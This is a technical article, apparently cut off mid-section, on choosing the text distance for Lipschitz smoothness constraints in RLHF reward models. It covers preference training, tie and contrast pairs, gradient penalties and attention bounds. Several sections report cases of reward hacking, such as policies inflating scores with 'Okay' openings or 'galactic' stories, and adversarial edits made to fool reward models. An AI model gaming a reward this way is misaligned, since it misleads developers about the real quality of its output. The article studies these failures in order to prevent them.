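# Which distance between texts a reward model's smoothness constraint should respect

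## What a smoothness constraint does and why it needs a distance

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use the score to train another language model, the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. A smoothness constraint, also called a Lipschitz constraint, limits how much the score can differ between two responses that are close to each other. Text has no built-in measure of closeness, so anyone who imposes the constraint has to choose one.

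### Training and using a reward model

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. For a prompt x, a person compares two responses and prefers one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability for that choice, σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

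loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over all pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The size of a difference does have a meaning. A gap of 0 stands for even odds, a gap of 1 for a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 5 for a chance above 99%.

The policy then trains on the scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the update makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives the usual objective as maximising the average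 of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the weight of the penalty. The KL penalty compares probabilities, so it needs no distance between texts.

A reward model's score is a stand-in for merit, meaning how good a response is by the standard the model should represent. Reward hacking is raising the score without raising the merit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, measured it in clinical counselling and story writing, two open-ended tasks where, unlike in mathematics or code, no program can check an answer. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and used outside benchmarks to estimate merit. In counselling, the score kept rising while the benchmark result peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay"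 rose from almost none to about 60%. In story writing, the benchmark result fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

More data did not fix this. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs targeting the habits they had found to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed (78.6% against 78.5%). The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and this time the policy picked up mostly different habits. A smoothness constraint is attractive here because it applies to every pair of texts, including pairs no annotator has seen.

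### Co-training and the cost of a jump

Another response to reward hacking is co-training: developers update the policy and the reward model in turn, each against the other's latest version. *Cooper* (2025) describes such a system and reports better results than with rule-based rewards or a learned reward model alone. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, write the contest as a single problem:

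min over r, max over π of [V(π) − V(π_ref)] + w · loss(r)

Here V(π) is the average score that r gives to the policy's responses, π_ref is a fixed comparison policy, loss(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the human preferences, and w is a weight. The policy's updates push its score up, while the reward model's updates push it down as far as agreement with the human data allows. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses a version in which the policy searches under a KL penalty for responses that expose the reward model's weaknesses, and the reward model then learns from those responses.

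Xu and colleagues point to the main difficulty, which is that the policy trains on a different reward model after each round, so the process may not converge. A sudden jump in the score makes matters worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. Fifteen score 0, and one scores 5 because it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. The average is 0.31, so the odd response stands 4.69 above it and the others 0.31 below. Had the phrase added only 0.5, the odd response would stand 0.47 above the average, and the push towards the phrase would be a tenth as strong. (The original form of the method also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which cancels the size of the jump in so simple a case. Baldo and colleagues leave that step out.)

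Under a fixed reward model, the policy would settle on the phrase. In co-training, the next reward model update may lower the phrase's score, and the policy then moves away from it. The fault can return once the reward model is no longer trained on examples of it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains a language model against a classifier that separates the model's text from human text, identifies this kind of cycling and forgetting by the classifier as common failures. It addresses them by training the classifier on a mixture of recent and older samples.

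Direct evidence that smoothness helps comes from robotics. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) trained simulated robots to imitate an expert, learning the reward function alongside the policy. They argue that narrow peaks in the reward produced peaks in the estimates of long-run return, and that the policy then overfitted to those. In their setting, the method worked well only with a penalty on steep changes in the reward. They also discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which general-purpose regularisers such as weight decay and dropout often did about as well. The result applies only partly to language models, because their training commonly scores a whole response at once, without a chain of estimated future returns through which a peak could spread.

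### The Lipschitz condition

Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the score of a response y. The reward model satisfies a Lipschitz condition under a distance d if

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L · d(y, y′)

for every two responses y and y′. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. It equals the largest ratio of score difference to distance that any pair of different texts reaches. A reward model is sharp under d when a small distance can bring a large change of score.

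Opening a response with "Okay" adds one word, so under a distance that counts changed words, the policy can gain at most L from the habit. This limit would slow the habit's spread but might not stop it, because the updates favour any response that scores above the average, even slightly. Rewriting a story around a galactic theme changes most of its words, so the same constraint would hardly limit the reward gained.

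A low L does not mean that a reward model is accurate. A reward model that gives every text the same score has L = 0 and is useless, so developers impose the condition alongside the Bradley-Terry loss. The case for the condition assumes that merit itself satisfies a Lipschitz condition under the chosen distance. Under this assumption, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairs of close responses with too large a score gap add to the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, in proportion to how often the policy produces such pairs. If merit jumps between two close texts, the proof does not apply, and the reward model's score should jump too.

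Not every way of assigning numbers to pairs counts as a distance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the axioms of a metric:

- d(y, y′) is never negative.
- d(y, y′) is zero exactly when y and y′ are the same text.
- d(y, y′) equals d(y′, y).
- d(y, y″) is at most d(y, y′) + d(y′, y″), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric relaxes one of these requirements by allowing a distance of zero between two different texts. When d(y, y′) = 0, the right-hand side of the Lipschitz condition is zero whatever L is, so the two scores must be equal. A developer may want this for two paraphrases, but it can also happen by accident when a model maps two different texts to the same vector and the developer measures distance between vectors.

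A toy example shows how much depends on d. Someone asks whether they can walk across an old bridge, which is in fact sound. Consider three answers and their scores:

- A, "The bridge is safe", scores 4.
- B, "The bridge is not safe", scores −1.
- C, "You can cross without danger", scores 3.5.

The first distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. For the second, readers rate how much two answers disagree on a scale from 0 to 5.

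| Pair | Score difference | Word edits | Difference per edit | Disagreement | Difference per unit of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 4.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 |

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of score gap to distance, so over these three texts it is 5 under word edits and 1 under disagreement. Both distances have a maximum of 5, so the difference does not come from the units. If a developer requires L ≤ 1, the scores can stay as they are under disagreement, but under word edits the score gap between A and B has to shrink from 5 to 1. The reward model can then assign at most a 73% probability to a person preferring the true answer to the false one. If the readers had put A and C at distance zero, no finite L would satisfy the condition, because their scores differ by half a point.

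All of this concerns smoothness over input texts. Researchers also study smoothness over a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which describes how much a result changes when the parameters shift slightly. The training method of Ackermann and colleagues, for instance, favours flat regions in the policy's parameters. The two kinds of smoothness are easy to confuse because developers often control smoothness over inputs through the parameters. In the standard example, given by Luo and colleagues, multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices gives a bound on its Lipschitz constant over inputs. This bound is calculated from the parameters, but it limits how much the output can change when the input changes.

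### Why text comes without a distance

Two images of the same size are equally long lists of pixel values, and the default distance between them is the length of the difference between those lists. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) calls this measurement straightforward and finds no clear counterpart for two sentences. Pixel distance is imperfect, since shifting a picture one pixel to the left changes many values without any difference a viewer would notice. Still, a small change in pixel values rarely alters what a picture shows, so it makes sense to require a model's output to stay nearly constant under such a change.

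A language model receives text as discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number that identifies a token is only a label, so tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. There is also no point halfway between "safe" and "unsafe" at which to measure a slope. Luo and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function of a vector is its steepest gradient. The penalty that Blondé and colleagues used acts on that gradient, which a string of words doesn't have.

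Texts also vary in length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that the Lipschitz methods for images assume inputs from a vector space of fixed dimension, while an insertion or deletion changes a text's length. Comparing texts position by position fails for the same reason, since one extra word at the start shifts every later word.

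The main problem is that a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of deleting a negation word, which changes the sentiment of the sentence. Conversely, answers A and C above give the same advice but share no words. Someone who measures wording will therefore disagree with someone who measures meaning about which texts are close, and neither is wrong. *PerturbScore* (2023) describes the standards for measuring changes to text as varied and subjective. Ackermann and colleagues, whose proof needs a distance between responses, concede that such a distance is "difficult to define for LMs".

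### Three candidates

Norms on embeddings measure the length of the difference between vectors a model computes from the texts. The model may compute one vector for each input token (token embeddings) or one for each whole text (text representations).

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Computing it requires no model, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues have trained small text classifiers with proven guarantees under this distance.

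A distance based on semantic equivalence is zero between two texts that have the same meaning in different words, which makes it a pseudometric. It requires a reliable way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (2025), which found leading reward models brittle under rewording, had to rely on machine-made paraphrases with no strict guarantee that they preserved meaning.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models against each of the three kinds of change in separate runs. Training on paraphrases left the reward models almost as easy to fool with string edits as before. Training on small shifts of the token embeddings helped somewhat, but much less than training on string edits.

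## First step: state which changes of text should move the score

Protection against one kind of change transfers poorly to others, so a developer has to decide which kinds matter before choosing a distance. The developer can record this decision in a specification, a list of pairs of responses that states whether each pair's scores should agree or differ. The developer should write the list before any training, because one written afterwards can easily end up describing whatever the reward model already does.

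### Tie pairs and contrast pairs

A tie pair consists of two responses of equal merit. Their scores may differ by no more than a tolerance t:

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ t

A contrast pair consists of two responses of different merit. The better one, y⁺, must outscore the worse one, y⁻, by at least a required gap m:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ≥ m

The Bradley-Terry model helps a developer choose the two numbers. With t = 0.5, the reward model may predict at most a 62% chance that a person prefers one of two tied responses. With m = 2, it must predict at least an 88% chance that a person prefers the better response in a contrast pair. A developer can also work backwards from annotators' choices. If a share p of annotators prefers one response, the matching score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.9 for a share of 95%.

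The running example is a question about whether someone can charge a certain battery overnight. Suppose doing so is safe.

| Answer | Text | Pair with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | "It is safe to charge this battery overnight." | |
| B | "It is not safe to charge this battery overnight." | contrast |
| C | "You can leave this battery plugged in until morning without danger." | tie |
| D | "It is safe to charge this batery overnight." | tie |
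| E | "Great question! It is safe to charge this battery overnight." | tie |

A, C, D and E should tie with one another, which makes six tie pairs, and B forms a contrast pair with each of them. The developer should list all six tie pairs, because C and D can each score within 0.5 of A and still be a full point apart.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In a spelling lesson, D is a worse answer than A. Annotators may like the compliment in E, but the developer may still decide that it should not raise the score. Texts with the same meaning can deserve different scores, so someone has to make these decisions.

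The required gap should be well above the tolerance, because otherwise the policy may gain as much by switching between equally good answers as by correcting a mistake. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the result depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The leading models it lists scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100.

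Tie pairs are useless alone, since a constant score satisfies all of them. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) makes the same point about models that answer questions about images: a reward for consistency alone reaches its maximum even when the model gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains policies to behave alike across versions of a prompt, identifies a subtler problem. A penalty that treats the versions symmetrically can close the gap by making the policy worse on the version it handled well. A reward model can likewise bring the scores of A and C together by lowering A's. This is a good reason to pair B with all four correct answers, so that none of their scores can fall to B's level.

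### Collecting the pairs

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) offer a workable method. They studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o edit worked answers to mathematics problems. For tie pairs, GPT-4o rephrased a step, made it wordier or terser, or reordered its clauses. For contrast pairs, it inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning or changed the numbers in the question while leaving the solution alone. Other contrast pairs matched a solution with the wrong question or with none at all.

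GPT-4o then checked that each tie pair had identical calculations and the same conclusion, and that each contrast pair contained the intended fault. People inspected only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. When a reward model misses a fault, its score barely changes, so no person looked at the pairs that count as oversights. Some of the inserted assumptions may have been harmless. A developer who uses this method should also have people read a random sample of the pairs with small changes.

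Open-ended answers have no calculations to compare. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The original and the rewrite form a contrast pair. To get tie pairs, they attached two existing answers to an unrelated question, where neither is any help. They trained on these with the loss

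tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69. It rises only to 0.72 at a difference of 0.5 but to 1.13 at a difference of 2, so in practice it tolerates small gaps. The researchers tried four ways of making tie pairs, and each gave better average results than training on contrast pairs without ties. One of the four was paraphrasing, and they warn that a paraphrase can change an answer's content by accident, the weakness already noted in *reWordBench*.

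Typing errors and empty additions are easier to produce because a script can swap or drop characters, or put "Great question!" in front of any answer. A script can also negate statements and change numbers, but someone has to confirm that the change matters to the question.

Similar prompts are another source of contrast pairs. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched existing datasets for prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour models. They kept prompts whose vectors from a separate sentence encoder had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so they were close in meaning but not equivalent. A reward model should score each prompt's answer above the other prompt's answer, even though both are fluent and each is correct for its own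 prompt. The 7-billion-parameter reward models of the time picked the right answer in 53.6% of cases, barely better than chance, while people managed about 83%.

A specification should also cover combinations of changes. RM-Bench, a benchmark that *RightDiff* (2026) uses, combines deliberate errors with superficial polish, so a reward model does well only if it gives substance more weight than polish. In the battery example, B should still score at least m below the misspelt D when "Great question!" is added before it.

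### The test of fit

With the pairs in hand, a developer can test a distance before training anything. A contrast pair needs a score difference of at least m, and the Lipschitz condition allows at most L · d, so:

L ≥ m/d for every contrast pair

For a tie pair, the same limit is a strong enough guarantee only if L · d is no greater than t:

L ≤ t/d for every tie pair

(A tie pair at distance zero sets no limit.) The closest contrast pair sets the highest floor for L, and the farthest tie pair sets the lowest ceiling. An L that respects both exists only if

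smallest contrast distance ≥ (m/t) × largest tie distance

With m = 2 and t = 0.5, m/t is 4, so every contrast pair must be at least four times as far apart as every tie pair. The units of distance don't matter, because changing them scales both distances equally.

Suppose the farthest tie pair is at distance 1. If the closest contrast pair is at distance 5, any L from 0.4 to 0.5 works. If the closest contrast pair is at distance 3, L must be at least 0.67 for the contrast pair and at most 0.5 for the tie pair, so no value works. For the battery answers, B has to be at least four times as far from A as C is. Counting changed words fails here for the same reason it failed on the bridge answers.

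The condition is necessary because both limits follow arithmetically from the Lipschitz condition, so more data or a larger model cannot get around them. A developer whose distance fails the test has to accept either a smaller gap between contrast pairs or a weaker guarantee on tie pairs. In the failing case above, keeping L at 0.5 preserves the guarantee but limits the closest contrast pair to a gap of 1.5. Raising L to 0.67 allows the full gap of 2, but it also allows the farthest tie pair to differ by 0.67. The reward model may still learn from examples to score that pair alike, but the constraint no longer ensures it.

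Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate reward model, and the test can also miss a conflict among three responses. Suppose a correct answer should beat a vague one by 2, and the vague one should beat a dangerous one by 2. The correct answer must then beat the dangerous one by 4, so those two must be eight times as far apart as the farthest tie pair. The test can detect the conflict if those two are listed as a contrast pair with a gap of 4.

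When a specification covers several prompts, the same two responses can be a tie under one prompt and a contrast pair under another. A and B form a contrast pair under the battery question, but under a question about the capital of Peru they are equally useless and should tie, as in the tie pairs of Srivastava and colleagues. A distance computed only from the responses is the same under both prompts, so it cannot be four times as large under one as under the other. Such ties can help in training, but they belong in the test only if the distance depends on the prompt or L may vary between prompts.

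### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

A model is excessively sensitive when its output changes but the right output doesn't, and excessively invariant when the right output changes but its own doesn't. In a reward model, excessive sensitivity violates tie pairs and excessive invariance violates contrast pairs. If a distance fails the test of fit, reducing one error can increase the other. The classic demonstrations are several years old and used small classifiers, which output categories rather than scores.

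In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images of handwritten digits so that each would look like a different digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images by program and 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program-altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones.

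One classifier was mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of this size. It kept the original label for 96% of the automatic images, but people saw a different digit in many of them, and the classifier agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but some images of different digits lay within the distance over which it guaranteed a constant answer. On the automatic images in which people saw a different digit from the original, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, and five classifiers defended against small changes agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

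Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that doesn't. This is a weaker condition than the test of fit, which requires a factor of m/t. They prove that building even an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task, because it would let you classify any input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. By the same reasoning, a distance that passed the test of fit on all possible responses would already contain much of the knowledge needed to judge merit. A realistic aim is a distance that passes on the pairs in the specification, so those pairs need to be chosen carefully.

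Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off in text. They call the two errors fickle and obstinate. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on sentences with words randomly replaced by synonyms. They then tried to fool the models by swapping in either synonyms, which should not change the answer, or a single antonym, which usually should.

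| Model | Synonym attacks that succeed, before and after | Antonym attacks that succeed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36% → 11% | 56% → 63% |
| RoBERTa | 31% → 10% | 56% → 67% |

When the researchers added or removed a "not", the trade-off appeared in a task of spotting duplicate questions, but not to a significant degree in the sentence task.

Chen and colleagues eased the conflict by training on both synonym and antonym pairs. They pulled a sentence's internal vector towards the vector of its synonym version and pushed it away from the vector of its antonym version, which changes the distance itself. For BERT, the success rate of antonym attacks fell from 57% to 34% and that of synonym attacks from 37% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy. Training on synonyms alone gave better protection against synonym attacks.

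Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with digits in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Training against small pixel changes cut accuracy on images with a changed meaning from 80% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79% accuracy under small pixel changes and 71% on images with a changed meaning. When an ordinary classifier was trained on 500 altered images with the labels that the generating program assumed, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten people, it fell only to 95%. Contrast pairs generated by a script carry the same risk of wrong labels.

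None of the newer tests measures both errors before and after smoothing a reward model, but several are relevant. Tiwari and colleagues examined two process reward models. On tie pairs, no harmless edit moved either model's average score by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changed numbers lowered the average by 0.85 in one model and 0.45 in the other, and an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15. Even the stricter model left many of the corrupted solutions near their original score. This is excessive invariance, although the experiment does not link it to robustness training.

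Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, saw a similar pattern when six leading language models of mid-2025 wrote programs for 50 coding problems. The models still produced the standard solution in 85% of cases after most of a problem's text was deleted. When a one-word change, such as "min" for "max", altered the task, only 54% of the programs changed accordingly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that defending against one class of attack sometimes raises vulnerability to others, and that results depend heavily on the chosen distance.

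The experiments of Tamber and colleagues are more encouraging. Their reward models averaged 63.3% accuracy on two preference benchmarks without robustness training and between 62.7% and 63.4% with it, so the training barely changed overall accuracy. One reason may be that most of their methods used a one-sided rule, under which an edited response may score lower than the original but not higher. This rule allows the score to fall when someone inserts "not" into A, but it also prevents the score from rising, as it should, when someone deletes the "not" from B. Paraphrase training, which pushes the two scores together whichever is higher, had the lowest average, 62.7%, though the difference is small. A Lipschitz condition also limits a fall in the score as strictly as a rise, so only the distance can separate the harmless misspelling in D from the negation in B.

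## Norms on token embeddings

A reward model first converts text into vectors, so measuring the distance between those vectors takes almost no extra computation. Using this distance also lets developers apply the Lipschitz methods that researchers built for images. But those methods deal with small shifts in the vectors, while a policy changes whole tokens.

### From a text to a distance

A language model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary. To read a text of n tokens, it looks up the n vectors and stacks them as the rows of a matrix E. The usual distance between two texts is the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices:

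‖E − E′‖ = √(‖e₁ − e′₁‖² + … + ‖eₙ − e′ₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the vectors at position i. Both matrices need the same number of rows, so a developer has to pad the shorter text with a filler vector. Inserting one word also shifts every later row.

The simplest vectors are one-hot, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Where two texts have the same token, the difference between the rows is zero. Where the tokens differ, it contains one 1 and one −1, which adds 1² + (−1)² = 2. Therefore

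‖E − E′‖² = 2 × (number of positions where the tokens differ)

Any single substitution gives a distance of √2. A hundred substitutions give a distance only ten times as large, because distance grows with the square root of the number of substitutions.

Learned embeddings, the vectors a model acquires in training, weight each substitution by the distance between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose that in the answer "It is safe to charge this battery overnight", "safe" has the vector (3, 1), while "fine" has (2, 1) and "unsafe" has (3, −1). Replacing "safe" with "fine" moves the text by 1, and replacing it with "unsafe" moves it by 2. This is better than one-hot vectors, which put both at 1.41, but it still fails the test of fit because no value of L works for both pairs. With a required gap of 2 and a tolerance of 0.5, L must be at least 1 for the contrast pair (safe/unsafe) and at most 0.5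 for the tie pair (safe/fine).

Real embeddings may separate such words less well than this. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) gives a good argument for using embedding distance in another task, next-word prediction. It shows that a model with a suitable Lipschitz property predicts similar next words after contexts with close embeddings, and it uses this to pool statistics across words such as "enormous" and "big". But similar words follow "It is safe to" and "It is unsafe to", so embeddings that work well for prediction can place opposites close together.

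The scale of the vectors is also arbitrary. In a simple network, a developer can halve every embedding and double the weights of the next layer, which doubles L without changing any score. If co-training updates the embeddings, the same L can restrict the reward model differently in each round, so it makes sense to freeze the embeddings or fix their length.

### Gradient penalties

The entries of E are real numbers, so the score has a gradient with respect to them, ∇r(E). The norm of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes in the steepest direction. For the largest gradient norm to equal the Lipschitz constant, Luo and colleagues add that the inputs should form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. This condition matters for text.

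A gradient penalty charges the reward model for steep gradients during training. One version suited to reward models is

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · average of max(0, ‖∇r(E)‖ − L)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each sampled point, the developer computes the score, differentiates it with respect to the embeddings, and squares any excess over L. The update then changes the reward model's parameters to shrink the excess. This means differentiating a quantity that is already a derivative, which makes training slower and more demanding of memory.

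The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network is called a critic and gives each sample a score. The critic is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, while the generator is trained to raise the scores of its samples. Without a limit on L, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. This setup resembles co-training, with the critic in place of the reward model.

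Early Wasserstein GANs limited L by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions and that their gradients vanished or exploded unless the range was just right. They replaced clipping with the penalty

10 · (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

where D is the critic and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. They considered it intractable to enforce the limit everywhere. Their penalty pushes the gradient norm towards 1 from both sides, because the ideal critic has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. A reward model has no such reason to be steep, so a one-sided penalty fits it better. On images, the two-sided version did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

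Gulrajani and colleagues also tried the method on text, using sentences cut to 32 characters. Each real sentence was a matrix of 32 one-hot rows. The generator produced 32 rows of probabilities, such as 70% for "e" and 30% for "a", and passed them straight to the critic. The researchers took the most probable character in each row only when reading out a finished sentence. One sample reads "Busino game camperate spent odea". The spelling is poor, but the generator had learned a good deal about the statistics of English. The researchers could not get comparable results from an ordinary GAN, and they doubted whether the approach would scale beyond a toy problem.

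Their explanation is geometrical. The possible rows of probabilities form a region whose corners are the one-hot vectors, and real text lies only at the corners. An ordinary discriminator can learn to reject everything away from the corners, and its gradient then gives the generator no useful direction. If the critic has a Lipschitz constraint, its score has to change gradually towards the corners, so the generator can follow the gradient.

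Other papers changed the penalty or the generator. *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017) applies the penalty at the generated samples instead of at points between real and generated samples. *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (2017) keeps the original penalty but uses a recurrent generator, because the earlier generator did not condition each character directly on those before it. *Language Modeling with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports signs of steadier training with a weaker and a modified penalty.

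These results carry over poorly to reward models. The penalty helped because the generator produced points between texts and followed the critic's gradient. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a policy samples whole tokens, so its responses are always actual texts, and it receives only their scores rather than the reward model's gradient.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

A developer can also shift the embeddings during training and teach the reward model to cope. For a small radius ε, the shift that raises the score fastest is

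δ = ε · ∇r(E) / ‖∇r(E)‖

and it raises the score by about ε‖∇r(E)‖. One way to use it is to shift the worse response of a preference pair so that its score rises, shift the better response so that its score falls, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the shifted pair. For small ε, this amounts to subtracting ε times both gradient norms from the score gap, so the reward model can recover the gap by flattening its gradients. With a larger ε, a search of several steps can find a sharp change further away, though it can also miss the worst one.

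The radius of the embedding shifts limits what a reward model can learn from training on them. With one-hot vectors, the nearest other text is 1.41 away, so a shift of length 0.1 never comes close to another text. This may partly explain why training on small embedding shifts protected the reward models of Tamber and colleagues much less than training on string edits did.

### Bounds on each layer

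Gradient penalties and perturbed embeddings check the reward model's smoothness only at sampled points. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of every layer gives a bound on the whole model that holds for all inputs, because the constants combine by simple rules. If one layer feeds into another, their combined constant is at most the product of the two constants. If a network adds two outputs, the constant of the sum is at most the sum of their constants. The constant for multiplication by a weight matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Developers can control this norm with spectral normalisation, which divides the matrix by its estimated spectral norm after each update.

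The product can be a very loose bound, because the worst input for one layer need not produce the worst input for the next. Residual connections in transformers, which add a block's input to its output, loosen it further. Even if each block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the bound after 24 such additions can reach 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A more basic problem is that ordinary self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Self-attention is the part of a transformer that replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from all positions. It computes the weights by taking dot products between the vectors and applying softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

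The proof is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. Position i then gives position j a weight proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ), where a is a learned constant. If xᵢ = 0, all weights are equal and the output at position i is the plain average. When xᵢ moves slightly away from 0, the output changes at the rate

a · (variance of the n numbers) + 1/n

With a = 1, the rate is 67 for the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. A small nudge to xᵢ moves weight from one extreme to the other, and the further apart the extremes are, the more the average moves. The variance has no upper bound, so no finite L works for all inputs.

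In practice, the inputs are bounded. A vocabulary has finitely many vectors, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that the normalisation layers inside a transformer also keep later vectors within a fixed size. Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, but Kim and colleagues warn that this is little help if the constant is very large.

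Castin and colleagues showed that for n vectors of norm at most R, the Lipschitz constant of a self-attention layer grows at most in proportion to √n. For moderate n, some inputs reach this rate, so a text 100 times as long can have a constant 10 times as large. On extracts of real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to n^¼, which makes the factor about 3. On inputs constructed to make the constant as large as possible, it again grew in proportion to √n.

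For very long texts, another bound takes over that does not depend on n at all. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives it as

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²)

where A is the matrix that produces the dot products and V is the matrix applied to the vectors before averaging. If ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 1, the bound is about 30 at any length. If ‖A‖R² = 10, it is 15 billion. Castin and colleagues show that exponential growth in R² is unavoidable in the worst case.

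The bound that grows with √n is much lower in that second example. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) quotes an explicit formula for it, which gives about 1,100 for 1,000 tokens. Multiplying this bound across 24 layers would still give 10⁷³. The paper also derives a local bound that accounts for how a layer divides its attention. This local bound is smaller when each position attends almost entirely to one token, or evenly to very many. Yudin and colleagues based a training penalty on it, which improved the robustness of image models.

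Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention layer to compute its weights from distances between vectors rather than dot products. The new layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for each text length. On a small task of predicting the next character, with a fixed learning rate, the best ordinary transformer reached a test loss of 1.017, and the best with the new attention 1.008. Scaling the new attention layers down to a constant below 1 raised the best loss to 1.029, and reaching that loss took 16 layers instead of 12.

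### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, bounded the Lipschitz constant of whole transformers throughout training. They limited the norm of each weight matrix after every update. They replaced the usual residual sum with a weighted average, so that a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 no longer doubles the bound for the whole network. They also scaled down the dot products in attention and removed the normalisation layers.

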